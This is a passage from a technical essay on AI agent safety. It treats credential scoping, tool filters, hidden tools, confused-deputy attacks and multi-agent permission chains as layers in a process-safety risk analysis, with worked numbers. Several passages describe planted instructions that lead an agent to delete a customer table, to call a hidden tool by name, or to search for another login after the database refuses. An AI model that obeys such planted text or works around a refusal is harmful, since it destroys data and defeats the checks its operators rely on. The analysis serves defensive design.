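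A small programming error can make such a filter fail. An early ScopeGate prototype checked whether a payment was greater than the ceiling, but ordinary greater-than comparisons with NaN ("not a number") are false, so the filter let a payment of NaN through. The corrected version accepts only a finite number within the permitted range.

The agent may also bypass the filter. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) discusses agents that operate research instruments, often through a control system called EPICS. It advises that scripts supplied to an agent should use the same controlled interface as the agent's other tools rather than open their own connections to the instruments. It also suggests a gateway that is read-only by default and allows writing only to the channels a task needs. It adds that even these limits do not replace safety interlocks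 at the instrument.

The filter is an active safeguard, and none of Kletz's strategies fits it well. The agent's program still holds all the authority, and the filter is an added part that can break. When it breaks, the token permits the deletion, which a read-only role would still have stopped. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) similarly concludes that runtime filtering alone usually cannot make a poorly scoped agent with broad tool access safe.

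A filter that asks a person to approve the call is partly procedural, and whether the person is asked may depend on how the tool is labeled. According to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, skips the prompt for a tool annotated as read-only and not destructive. If a developer mislabels a delete tool this way, the user gets no prompt.

### A broad token with its dangerous tools hidden

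The program can also leave the delete tool off the list shown to the model. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) treat a tool's visibility as temporary authority. They argue that an agent asked only to summarize an email should not see tools for sending or deleting email. A guardrail checks an action that the agent has attempted, while their method controls whether the action is "available to attempt" at all. It shows a risky tool only when the goal requires it and there is trusted evidence of permission, such as a confirmed recipient.

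This resembles inherent safety, but the guarantee holds only under the stated condition that the serving software treats the visible list as the complete list of tools the agent can call. Otherwise, the tools are merely hidden. The model can still guess a name such as "delete_customer_table" or read it in planted text. If the model outputs that name, the program finds the tool in its full registry and runs the call with the broad token. The deletion goes through without an explicit decision to allow it or a malfunction in any component.

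Hiding tools from the model without checking its calls is closest to procedural safety because it depends on the model keeping to the list. It may *simplify* the agent's choices and so prevent some honest mistakes. Adding a check when the model makes a call turns the design into a broad token behind a filter. Uppala adds this check to catch tool names that the model invents or copies from an attacker. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that recomputes the caller's permitted tools at every call and returns a 403 error for anything else. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the host checks a closed list before it sends anything, so if the list allows only searching, a call to delete all of a user's messages never reaches the network.

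Removing the delete tool from the program's registry is stronger than hiding it from the model, because the program then has no delete function to run. But the program still holds the broad token, so if the agent also has a general tool that runs any database command, it can send the same deletion through that tool.

### The seven designs compared

| Design | What decides when the agent asks to delete the production table | What must go wrong for the table to be lost | Nearest class | Strategy |
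|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credential issued | Nothing, if there is no route; otherwise the login check | The database accepts connections without a login | Inherent | Minimise |
| OAuth token without the delete scope | The web service's scope check | The check is missing or wrong, or a user approves a wider token | Active | Minimise |
| Read-only database role | The database's permission check | The check fails, or the role has permissions nobody intended | Active | Minimise |
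| Separate copy of the data | Nothing; the deletion affects only the copy | Changes to the copy reach production | Inherent for production data, with a passive barrier | Substitute |
| Short-lived credential for one task | The issuer in advance, then the service's checks | The issuer grants too much, or a check fails | Active, partly procedural | Minimise |
| Broad token behind a filter | The filter | The filter errs, or the agent goes around it | Active | None |
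| Broad token with hidden tools | Nothing outside the model | The model names the hidden tool | Procedural | Simplify, weakly |

Every design listed in the table also fails if the agent can reach an administrator's credential for production, or a service that will delete the database table for it.

### Access lists and object capabilities

Computer scientists distinguish more exactly between lacking an ability and being refused. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) begins with a grid that has programs down the side, resources across the top and permitted actions in the cells. An access list is a column of this grid, which belongs to a resource and records which programs may use it. One way to picture capabilities is as a row, which belongs to a program and records the resources it may use.

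Miller's group argue that the grid leaves out how a program refers to a resource, which makes access lists and capabilities look like the same information stored in different ways. With access lists, any program can name a resource, such as "customers", and the system looks up whether to allow the request. In an object-capability system, a program cannot form the request without a reference that both identifies the resource and carries the authority to use it.

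Unix file descriptors come close to this. A descriptor is a number that stands for a file the program already has open. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, explains that a program cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a descriptor, but has to inherit one or receive it from another program. A launcher can therefore open a single file and pass the descriptor to a compiler, which needs no permission to open other files by name.

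In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk define the difference formally using a small programming language. Each memory location *r* has an owner, *O(r)*, and each piece of code runs with an authority, *ρ*. Under both access control and capabilities, the code may write to the location only if *ρ ≥ O(r)*. The access-control rules test this condition whenever the code writes. The capability rules test it earlier, whenever the code obtains a value that would let it write, so no further test is needed when it does.

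Under both the access-control rules and the capability rules, code provably cannot write where it lacks the authority, so either system would protect the table from a direct delete request. The systems differ when code merely stores a write reference that it is not entitled to use, which the access-control rules allow and the capability rules stop. To the agent, the reference is simply absent, but in this model the capability system keeps it absent by inspecting every value the code computes.

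An ordinary OAuth token resembles what Miller and colleagues call a key, which people can copy and which is separate from the door it opens, so it is not an object capability in this strict sense. A typical agent separates the two further, because the model only names a table and the surrounding program attaches whatever credential someone configured, so the model cannot specify which authority to use. Miller calls authority that a program exercises without selecting it "ambient authority". A read-only agent can therefore still name the customer table in a delete request, and the database has to refuse it. Only withholding the credential or supplying a separate copy of the data comes close to leaving the agent with no reference to the table.

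### Deletion and disclosure

A read-only role stops the maintenance agent from deleting customer records, but it lets the agent read all of them. If someone plants an instruction to copy the records into an email, the database will still allow the read because the role permits it. The role therefore protects against disclosure only for the tables it excludes.

This follows from Hendershot's rule that a process is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Deletion and disclosure are separate scenarios, and a credential's entry in the table applies only to deletion. Preventing disclosure requires limiting what the agent can read or where it can send what it has read. *DelegateGuard* makes a similar distinction between security labels, which restrict the movement of data, and capabilities, which also record details such as who holds an authority and for what purpose.

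Read access can also cause harm, because what an agent reads in one place can influence what it does in another. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox is both a resource to protect and a source of hostile instructions. An agent with read-only access to the inbox and write access to a calendar cannot change the inbox, but a message there might lead it to cancel every meeting.

### The confused deputy

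An agent may lack permission to delete a table and still cause its deletion by asking a service that has permission. The classic account is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, could write to its own directory to record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

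Every check worked as its designers intended. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Capabilities were a more general solution. The compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would supply a separate reference for the debugging output. A user who had no reference to the billing file could not supply one to the compiler.

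*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the idea to agents. It defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent acts for a user on a resource that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. In its example, an employee with no access to the salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer.

The maintenance agent could instead be the requester in such an exchange. Suppose it has a read-only role but can call an archiving service that deletes old records after storing them elsewhere. It asks the service to purge the customer table. The service connects with its own login, which permits deletion, so the database carries out the purge. The agent's read-only role has no effect because the service didn't use it to connect. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) investigates the condition that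 makes this possible by testing whether MCP servers check authorization for each call or reuse authorization they already hold.

One remedy is to give the service only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls for this kind of limit. If the agent may read and the archiving service may read and delete, they share only the permission to read, so the purge fails. The limit works only if the database or the service can identify on whose behalf the request is made.

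Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack either, because an attacker can influence what a deputy does without naming the resource. For instance, a nightly job might delete every customer record marked "inactive". An agent that may edit only the status field could mark every record inactive, and the job would delete them all using its own references. Rajani and colleagues propose instead tracking where data came from, including data that affects which branch of a program runs, so that untrusted input cannot determine what a privileged program writes.

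### Permissions combined across agents

A similar loss can occur when work passes through several agents, each with narrow permissions. In one possible setup, a support agent can write change requests, a review agent can approve them, and a deployment agent can run only approved changes. The support and review agents have no database login. If a planted instruction leads the support agent to request deletion of the customer table and the review agent approves the request, the deployment agent will delete the table with a valid credential.

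Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss such arrangements. He uses "gatekeeping" for the review agent's kind of power, which is to enable an action that it cannot perform itself. His proposed analysis starts with a tree of the organization, in which the whole company has depth 0, departments have depth 1, and so on. The distance between actions on two different resources is

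*d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)*

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and *F* is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. Actions in different departments are therefore 0.5 to 1 apart, and actions on different resources in the same department (but in different units within it) are 0.125 to 0.25 apart.

The analyst draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The largest relevant distance between their actions must also reach a threshold that the company sets. Following the arrows shows which agents' permissions might combine. Parisel describes this as a conservative measure of configuration risk, and an arrow is not evidence that one agent will influence the other.

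The distance does not depend on what an operation does, so two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero even if one reads it and the other deletes it. With a threshold of 0.3, the support, review and deployment agents would have no arrows between them if all their resources belonged to one department, even though together they could delete the department's database. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary least privilege and other local controls.

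Credentials that can only get narrower as agents pass them on do not help here. Macaroons, for example, are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them, so they would prevent the support agent from giving another agent more authority than it has. But the support agent passes on a request and the review agent passes on an approval, and neither hands over a database permission. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of individually permitted actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

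## Should least privilege lower the initiating frequency or earn credit as a layer?

A read-only role can be seen as part of the design, because an administrator grants it, or as a safeguard, because the database blocks delete requests under it. Published guidance on LOPA does not appear to cover agent credentials, so arguments for either view apply rules for industrial plants to software by analogy.

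### The case for the starting frequency

The argument for lowering the starting frequency runs as follows:

1. A design change that makes the starting event rarer belongs in the initiating event frequency.
2. A missing permission makes the harmful act unavailable, whatever the agent decides.
3. The missing permission therefore belongs in the initiating event frequency.

Hendershot's rule about design changes is hard to dispute. The claim about missing permissions also has some merit, because a read-only agent gets the same error message whether it misread its instructions or an attacker misled it.

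Analysts of industrial plants also sometimes count protective features in the starting frequency, and those features then earn no credit as layers. *LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) reproduces part of a hazard study from a petrochemical site that draws liquid from spherical storage tanks. One cause is an operator failing to switch away from a nearly empty sphere in time, which the team expected 0.01 times a year. The team listed two existing protections, a level indicator with a low-level alarm and the practice of drawing from two spheres at once. It marked each of them "not IPL; part of the cause", where IPL stands for independent protection layer. Presumably the figure of 0.01 already accounted for both. The team noted that a separate alarm with its own transmitter might count as a layer if the operator could respond quickly enough.

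However, the two premises concern different events. A missing permission prevents the deletion, but the agent can still send the request. If the request is the starting event, it happens as often as before. A relief valve keeps a vessel from bursting whatever the control loop does, but engineers don't assign the loop a lower failure rate because of the valve. The conclusion follows only if the analyst defines the starting event as something the missing permission prevents.

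### The case for a protection layer

The opposing argument is that least privilege acts after the initiating event, so it should count as a layer. AIChE's *LOPC Survey* quotes a definition of a safeguard as something that would likely "interrupt the chain of events following an initiating cause" or reduce the impact of the loss. A database that rejects a delete request fits this definition, because the agent has already made its mistake and the rejection prevents a loss.

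The refusing software can also fail, through a missing check or an inherited permission, and a PFD is a measure of exactly that.

Most of the seven attributes that CCPS requires of a protection layer are easier to demonstrate for a database role than for a valve. An auditor can list the role's permissions, log in under it and try to delete a scratch table. The database can log every refusal. The company can restrict who may grant permissions and require a second person to review each grant. Functionality needs some care, because a role that forbids deletion but permits editing would still let the agent overwrite every record with blanks.

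The draft standard in Frederickson's copy also requires "specificity", meaning that a layer exists solely to prevent or mitigate one potentially hazardous event. A strict reader could deny credit to a database's permission system because it handles every statement that anyone sends. But Bridges and Casarez accept an ordinary control loop as a layer if its normal action would compensate for the initiating event, even though the loop routinely serves other purposes. Under their rules, a permission check that also does routine work could still qualify.

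Independence is harder to show. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that where the failure of ordinary equipment raises the demand rate on a safety system, designers should consider how often and in what ways that equipment fails, and keep it separate from the safety system. An agent that sends delete requests is like the ordinary equipment, and the database's permission check is like the safety system. The check usually runs in a different program, often on a different machine, and the model's misreading of an instruction does not change the permissions of the agent's database role.

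People can connect the two, however. Bridges and Casarez give no credit for an operator's response if that operator's error started the scenario. Bridges and colleagues go further and count each work group, such as an operating shift, only once in a scenario. Suppose a user asks the maintenance agent to delete the wrong table, the database refuses, and the program offers the user a wider token. The user will probably approve it, having just asked for the deletion. Under the plant rule, that approval could not earn credit. The role would also provide little protection, because the person whose error started the scenario can remove the limit.

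An attacker can also connect the agent and the role. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, extend the method to plants whose control equipment is open to cyber attack. Plants normally keep the control system physically separate from the safety system, but many join them with a data link. An attacker who takes over one system can use the link to reach the other, so the chance of losing both is no longer the product of two separate chances. For a reactor control testbed at Qatar University, Tantawy et al. put the chance of a successful direct attack on the controller at 0.033 and the chance of reaching it from a compromised safety system at 0.28, more than eight times as high. They assigned these probabilities for illustration, using their own penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, and note that researchers have no agreed data of this kind.

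The maintenance agent could have a similar link to an administrator's credential. An attacker might plant instructions in a customer record to delete the customer table and, if the database rejects the command, to search the machine for another login. The planted text would then both cause the delete request and help defeat the safeguard. An agent that merely misreads its instructions hasn't been told to look for another login, although it might do so anyway if it treats the rejection as an obstacle to its task. Since LOPA calculates the risk from each cause separately, an analyst can assign the same read-only role a low PFD for misread instructions and a much higher one for planted text.

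### Attempted and permitted harmful calls

Much of the dispute disappears once the analyst has to write down the initiating event. An *attempted harmful call* is a harmful request that the agent issues, whether or not the service carries it out. A *permitted harmful call* is one that the agent issues while a reachable credential allows it. A simple equation connects them:

*permitted harmful calls per year = attempted harmful calls per year × probability that a reachable credential allows the call*

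If the initiating event is the attempted call, the permission check comes after it and acts as a layer, and the probability in the equation is that layer's PFD. If the initiating event is the permitted call, the starting frequency already includes that probability, and a narrower scope makes the event rarer. The argument from premises then works, because a missing permission prevents the initiating event. Analysts using either definition multiply the same two numbers, so they should get the same product.

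The attempted call is usually the better initiating event. An attempted deletion is enough to start the sequence, just as a control loop's failure is enough even when a relief valve is ready to open. A permitted call combines the agent's error with a second condition, that the credential allows the call. It is also very close to the loss, since the database will carry out the deletion and only a backup can help afterwards. Starting there is like starting the strong vessel's calculation at "pressure exceeds the vessel's rating".

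Refused calls are useful evidence too. In a plant, Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever something challenges the last one or two layers, or staff find a layer in a failed state. They think a site should report 20 to 100 near misses for each loss, and they put the industry's actual ratio at about 2. A database log can record every refused deletion automatically. If attempts rise from one a year to one a week after a model update, an analyst who counts them will see that the agent has become more dangerous. An analyst who counts only permitted calls may miss the change until a deletion succeeds.

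Permitted calls are still a sensible starting event in some cases. A service may not log refusals, or the agent's software may discard forbidden calls before anyone can count them. A designer comparing two proposed systems may have no record of attempts for either and know only which operations each would permit.

When a credential permits harm to only some targets, two scenarios describe its effect better than one scenario with an average probability. Suppose an agent's login permits deletion in 30 of a company's 100 tables. If harmful calls fell evenly across the tables, 30% of them would succeed, giving the permission check a PFD of 0.3. That is too weak for a layer, since both the draft standard and Bridges and Casarez require at least a tenfold reduction. But the 0.3 is an average. The check protects 70 tables about as well as a read-only role would and gives the other 30 no protection.

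The same equipment can also be a layer in one calculation and the cause in another. In the reactor example in Frederickson's copy, the control system gets a PFD of 0.1 when the cause is a loss of cooling water. In the next row, the steam control loop fails, and the team leaves the control system's entry blank because its failure started the scenario. Similarly, a read-only role can count as a layer when the cause is the agent's error, but not when the cause is an administrator's mistake in setting up the role, because the role has then already failed.

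### Credentials that are only sometimes reachable

An analyst might prefer to treat the permission as an enabling condition, like the freezing weather in the Houston example. AIChE's *Overview of conditional modifiers* associates enabling conditions with the events leading up to a release. The share of time that the agent can reach a delete credential seems to fit. If the agent holds one for ten minutes a day, the analyst could multiply the number of attempts by about 0.007.

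Bridges and colleagues call this kind of calculation "time at risk" and consider it a very dangerous misuse of enabling conditions. Their example is an eight-hour batch reaction in which a loss of cooling causes a runaway only during a critical two-hour period. An analyst who counts only the cooling failures that begin in those two hours will miss earlier failures that still leave the reactor without cooling when the period begins, such as a pump that has already tripped or a valve that someone left closed the day before. If the operators haven't checked the cooling water, they won't discover the failure until the reaction runs away.

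An agent can carry a latent fault in the same way. A planted instruction may enter its notes in the morning, when it holds no credential that permits deletion, and have no effect until the agent receives the ten-minute credential in the afternoon. The factor of 0.007 would leave out almost all such cases.

In a plant, the remedy is to check the system's state before the dangerous phase begins. Bridges and colleagues accept a time-at-risk factor if the site first runs a dummy batch to test the controls and utilities. For an agent, the closest equivalent would be issuing the credential only to a fresh process with no earlier notes and with a task that someone has checked. Even then, the factor would be too low if the agent's mistakes cluster in those ten minutes.

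### When attempts are frequent

An agent may attempt deletions so often that the usual LOPA product overstates the risk. Bridges and colleagues call this *high-demand mode*, where the layer's own failure rate replaces the frequency of demands in the calculation.

The failure rate follows from the PFD. Suppose a layer breaks λ times a year on average, and the site tests it every *T* years and repairs any fault. A fault that appears at a random moment lasts on average *T*/2 until the next test. The layer therefore spends a fraction λ*T*/2 of its time broken, which is also the chance that a demand finds it broken:

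*PFD = λ × T / 2, so λ = 2 × PFD / T*

In the earlier example, with a PFD of 0.01, one test a year and ten demands a year, this formula gives the corrected estimate of 0.02 accidents a year instead of 0.1. The true figure is slightly lower because, if demands arrive at random, the annual test finds about a tenth of the breakdowns before the next demand arrives.

For an agent that often attempts deletions, the correction moves the read-only role into the starting frequency, even if the analyst first treated it as a layer. The initiating event is now the failure of the permission check, so the analyst can't also claim a PFD for that check. This reduction differs from the one in the argument from premises. A restorable backup could still earn its own credit if it is independent.

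The role is still a safety system when it is counted in the frequency column. Under HSE's guidance, a control system in continuous or high-demand mode is safety related if the plant's operator claims a failure rate below 0.00001 an hour to show that a risk is tolerable. That is about 0.09 failures a year, so a claim of 0.02 a year would make the system safety related.

Demands from agents are also hard to count, because agents often retry failed requests. Suppose one misread instruction produces five delete requests in a minute, and the role's permissions are the same for all five. The analyst should count them as one demand, since the first request would cause the loss if the role allowed deletion. Counting all five would multiply the usual LOPA estimate by five without any change in the risk.

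Software can also run tests very often. A scheduled job could check the agent role's permissions on the customer table every day and try a deletion on a scratch table. If the failure rate stayed at 0.02 a year, daily tests would reduce the PFD to about 0.00003. Ten demands a year would then be few compared with 365 tests, so multiplying the demand frequency by the PFD would again be valid and would give about 0.0003 losses a year. This estimate covers only faults that the job can detect. A forgotten administrator key would not appear in the role's permissions and could easily be the larger risk.

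### A misconfigured role is not a worn valve

The high-demand formula describes equipment that breaks at random and stays broken until someone tests it. A valve can fail this way as it corrodes or clogs, but a database role usually fails because a person grants too much access or overlooks an inherited permission. Every harmful call that the permission covers then succeeds until someone corrects the mistake.

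The draft standard requires a layer's design to address systematic failures, including those caused by people's mistakes, as well as random ones. Bridges and colleagues complain that the usual calculations for automatic safety systems cover only the instruments and leave out human errors, such as leaving the system in bypass or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. A system that looks excellent on paper may therefore perform far worse in the plant. For a database role, such errors probably account for most of the risk.

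A PFD of 0.01 can therefore describe different situations, again with ten attempts a year. If each call had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be 0.1 successful deletions a year. If the check started out sound but broke at random, and the company tested it yearly, there would be about 0.02 losses a year. The figure might instead be the chance that a new role is wrong from the day an administrator creates it, which is not a yearly rate. Among a hundred agents with roles created this way, one would lose its table after about five weeks on average, and the other ninety-nine would be safe for as long as nobody changed their roles.

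Tantawy and colleagues derive a result that helps explain the difference. If *k* initiating events occur in a year and the layers fail together with probability *p* each time, the expected number of accidents is *kp*. Averaging over *k* gives *pλ*, where λ here is the expected number of initiating events per year. The derivation does not require the events to follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for random failures. Tantawy and colleagues consider this important because that distribution describes cyber attacks poorly.

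The formula still holds as an average across the hundred roles. One agent in a hundred makes ten successful delete calls a year, which averages 0.1 per agent. But that agent's first call deletes the table, and the other nine have nothing left to delete. Unless someone restores the table without correcting the role, the company has one loss rather than the ten the formula gives.

A better model for a role starts with changes to its permissions. Suppose administrators change the agent's role, or a role it inherits from, twelve times a year, and one change in 200 grants deletion by mistake (these numbers are invented). That makes 0.06 misconfigurations a year. If the company reviews permissions once a year and the agent attempts ten deletions a year, about nine in ten misconfigurations will lead to a loss before the review, or roughly 0.05 losses a year. If someone instead tests the role immediately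 after every change and catches nine in ten mistakes, the estimate falls to about 0.005. A role therefore needs a test whenever its permissions change, rather than at fixed intervals as in the valve formula.

Updates to the database software and changes to the agent's machine can also widen the agent's access without any change to the role, so an occasional scheduled test would still be useful.

### Whether "design" becomes an excuse for neglect

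If a company treats scope as part of the design, it might forget about it. A protection layer has a number, a test schedule and usually an owner, but people tend to think of a design as finished. Bridges and Casarez's labelling rules give this worry some support, because they let a site run a safeguard to failure if the team has not labelled it an independent protection layer and it does not support one. A read-only role without that label might get no maintenance.

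In the same paper, however, Bridges and Casarez argue that letting an initiating event frequency drift upward is no different from letting a layer fail, because either makes the accident more frequent. They want inspection and maintenance for both, and data to support both numbers. One of their model data sheets gives catastrophic pump seal failure a generic frequency of 0.001 a year. To keep using that figure, staff typically look for leaks every week and monitor emissions every month. A site that wants its own figure also has to record seal failures for each type of pump and adjust the frequency if necessary. Where environmental rules don't set the schedule, an independent auditor should review the records every five years.

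Inherently safer features need upkeep too. *Layer of protection analysis and inherently safer processes* (Dowell, 1999) discusses how to estimate the risk reduction from some of these features. It also covers their maintenance requirements and the control of later changes.

Bridges and Casarez also describe an audit that treats causes and safeguards alike. For each hazard study, the auditor picks at least three scenarios with severe consequences, selects about five causes and ten safeguards from them, and traces each one to its maintenance or training records. Their sample sheet lists pump failures and heat exchanger tubes alongside relief valves and operators' responses.

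An agent's operator could apply the same audit to a claimed frequency of permitted harmful calls. The records would have to list every credential the agent can reach, who last reviewed the permissions, and what the logs have recorded since. Evidence for a lower frequency of attempted calls would have to come from the agent's behaviour. Bridges and colleagues say that procedures, training and drills can reduce the frequency of human error as an initiating event. Clearer instructions or a better model might do the same for an agent, but that improvement would not come from the agent's role.

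A short clean record is weak evidence in either case. Bridges and colleagues warn that plant staff often claim better reliability than the published figures without enough years of operation to support it. If an agent has run for three months with no attempted deletions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about twelve a year, assuming attempts arrive at random. The record also becomes less relevant when the agent's model is replaced, because the new model may behave differently.

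In principle, then, a company still has to maintain the role even if it calls the role "design". In practice the worry is partly justified, because Bridges and Casarez also report that many companies fail to extract the critical causes from their worksheets for maintenance. Such a company would probably maintain a read-only role better if it credited the role as a layer.

### When each placement is consistent

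The right entry depends on the initiating event and on how often the agent places demands on the permission check. These conditions apply the plant rules to a read-only role by analogy:

| Initiating event | Entry for the role | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted harmful call, at most two per test interval | A PFD, as a protection layer | The frequency includes refused calls. The cause does not also weaken the role or lead the agent to another credential. Someone tests the role on schedule and after every change. |
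| Attempted harmful call, more than two per test interval | The rate at which the permission check or its settings become faulty, as the starting frequency | The analyst discards the rate of attempts and claims no PFD for the role. The rate includes administrators' mistakes. |
| Permitted harmful call | A lower starting frequency | The estimate covers every reachable credential. The analyst claims no PFD for the same check. Someone maintains and audits the figure. |

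A design that gives the agent no credential and no route to the database may justify deleting the scenario, under the same strict conditions that apply to the strong vessel.

A company also has to use the same initiating event for every agent it compares. One team might enter 0.01 permitted calls a year and no PFD for the role, while another enters one attempted call a year and a PFD of 0.01. Their starting frequencies differ by a factor of a hundred, although the estimated risk is the same. A manager who looked only at the frequency column would wrongly conclude that the second team's agent needed more spending.

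## Double counting, worked through with numbers

Counting a credential limit both as a lower starting frequency and as a protection layer makes the risk look smaller than it is. The database agent example shows by how much, using invented figures that are round enough to check by hand.

Suppose the agent attempts ten harmful calls a year, each a request to delete the customer table. It normally works under a read-only role, but the company issues it a write credential whenever it needs to apply a change. One in ten of the harmful attempts comes while the agent can reach a write credential. This is a share of attempts rather than working hours, because harmful calls may cluster when the agent holds the credential.

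Two more safeguards can prevent a permitted call from causing the harm, the permanent loss of the table. A reviewer on another team has to approve any deletion that passes the database's permission check, and misses one harmful deletion in ten. If the deletion goes ahead, the company restores the table from a backup, and one restoration in ten fails. Each safeguard therefore has a PFD of 0.1. We assume for now that they are independent of each other and of the agent's credentials.

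### One reduction entered once or twice

An analyst who puts the credential limit in the starting frequency begins with permitted calls:

*10 × 0.1 = 1 permitted harmful call a year*

*1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 losses a year*

An analyst who treats it as a layer begins with attempts and gives the limit a PFD of 0.1:

*10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 losses a year*

Both expect one loss in a hundred years. An analyst who starts from one permitted call a year and then lists the read-only role as a layer gets a tenth of that:

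*1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 losses a year*

Double counting is easy when different people fill in different columns. A security engineer might give a figure of one harmful call a year without explaining that it excludes refused calls. A colleague might then notice that the read-only role isn't listed as a safeguard and add it.

If the company tolerates at most 0.003 losses a year, double counting changes its decision. The correct estimate is more than three times the limit, so the company has to reduce the risk, for example by adding another layer or issuing the write credential less often. The double-counted estimate is a third of the limit, so the company would leave the agent as it is. With a hundred such agents, it would expect to lose one table every ten years but would actually lose about one a year.

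A tenfold mistake from double counting matters even though every LOPA input is uncertain by about a factor of ten. Ordinary uncertainty can raise or lower an estimate, but double counting always lowers it, and does so for every agent the company assesses in the same way.

AIChE describes a plant calculation with the same choice. A small building contains instruments that run on nitrogen, and a large enough leak could leave too little oxygen to breathe. An analyst can count every leak and multiply by the fraction that would make the air dangerous, or work out the smallest dangerous leak and count only leaks at least that large. Either method is sound, but doing both would remove the small leaks twice.

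Real studies contain such mistakes. After the 2005 explosions and fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, fuel storage companies sent LOPA studies of tank overfilling to HSE. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined fifteen of these studies, seven in detail. They worked from the documents alone, so they may have misjudged some sites.

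One of these sites receives ethanol by ship 14 times a year. For a ship carrying too much, the study multiplied 14 by the probabilities of a wrong document (0.001), a mistaken cargo check (0.001) and a tank operator failing to monitor the transfer (0.1). This gives a starting frequency of 0.0000014 a year, or once in about 700,000 years. The study then listed operators watching the level gauges as its first protection layer. Chambers and colleagues warn that this may count the same monitoring twice. If it does, removing the 0.1 from the starting frequency makes the estimate ten times as high.

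### When the restriction can fail

So far the read-only role has been perfect whenever no write credential was reachable. A fuller formula allows for missed checks and inherited permissions:

*permitted harmful calls a year = f × w + f × (1 − w) × e*

Here *f* is the number of attempts a year, *w* is the share the agent makes while it can reach a write credential, and *e* is the chance that the restriction fails on any one of the other attempts. The term *f × w* counts calls that a credential allows, and the rest of the formula counts calls that the database should refuse but doesn't.

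Suppose *e* is 0.01 and the company tests the role every week. Ten attempts a year are few compared with 52 tests, so the correction for high-demand mode does not apply. The formula gives

*10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 permitted harmful calls a year*

After the reviewer and the backup, that is 0.0109 losses a year.

An analyst might instead use the weekly test results to give the restriction a PFD of 0.01 and apply it to all ten attempts. That gives 0.1 permitted calls and 0.001 losses a year, which underestimates the risk about elevenfold even though the analyst has counted the restriction only once. The tests measured how often the database refuses a deletion when the agent has only its read-only role. In one attempt out of ten, the agent can also reach a credential that permits the deletion, so the 0.01 does not apply to that attempt.

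To treat the restriction as a single layer, the analyst needs its overall PFD, which is *w + (1 − w) × e*, or 0.109. Plant engineers use the same arithmetic when a layer can fail in two ways. In the ethanol study, the gauges failing and the operator not responding each have a probability of 0.1, so the layer's PFD is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. For a relief valve with an isolation valve, the highest probabilities Bridges and colleagues report from plant sites give 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02, or about 0.06. The CCPS committee's figure of 0.1 is the next power of ten above that.

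Changing *w* and *e* shows where an improvement would help. Each row keeps ten attempts a year and the same reviewer and backup:

| Share of attempts with a write credential reachable (*w*) | Chance that the restriction fails (*e*) | Permitted harmful calls a year | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any value | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.298 | 0.0030 |
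| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Making the permission check ten times as reliable barely changes the estimate. Even a perfect check would leave 0.01 losses a year, because it cannot block actions the credential allows. To get below the limit of 0.003, the company has to cut the share of attempts made with a write credential to about 2%. The PFD of 0.01 is correct for all ten attempts only in the last row, where the agent can never reach a write credential.

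### What each probability has to describe

The full estimate is a chain in which each probability depends on what came before:

*losses a year = attempts a year × P(a credential allows the call) × P(the reviewer misses it, given an allowed call) × P(the backup fails, given an allowed call that the reviewer missed)*

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds whether or not the safeguards are independent. LOPA simplifies it by dropping the words after "given", which is safe only if dropping them doesn't change the probabilities. According to training slides from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, part of HSE, the protection layers, the initiating event and the conditional modifiers all have to be independent (HSL, 2016). Conditional modifiers are probabilities such as the chance that somebody is nearby when a toxic gas escapes.

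Each number in the chain has to describe only the calls that remain after the earlier factors are applied. An analyst can break this rule without listing the read-only role twice. None of the plant sources discusses AI agents, but four of the mistakes have close equivalents in those sources.

### Incident rates from agents with narrow credentials

A company that wants a starting frequency will probably look at its own history. Suppose it has run a hundred of these agents for a year, and its incident register lists 109 harmful deletions that the databases allowed, or 1.09 per agent per year. The register omits refused requests because nobody thought of them as incidents.

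If an analyst enters 1.09 as the number of attempts and multiplies by 0.109 for the restriction, the result is about 0.12 permitted calls and 0.0012 losses a year. Both figures are too low by a factor of nine, because every agent in the register already had the read-only role and the 1.09 includes its effect.

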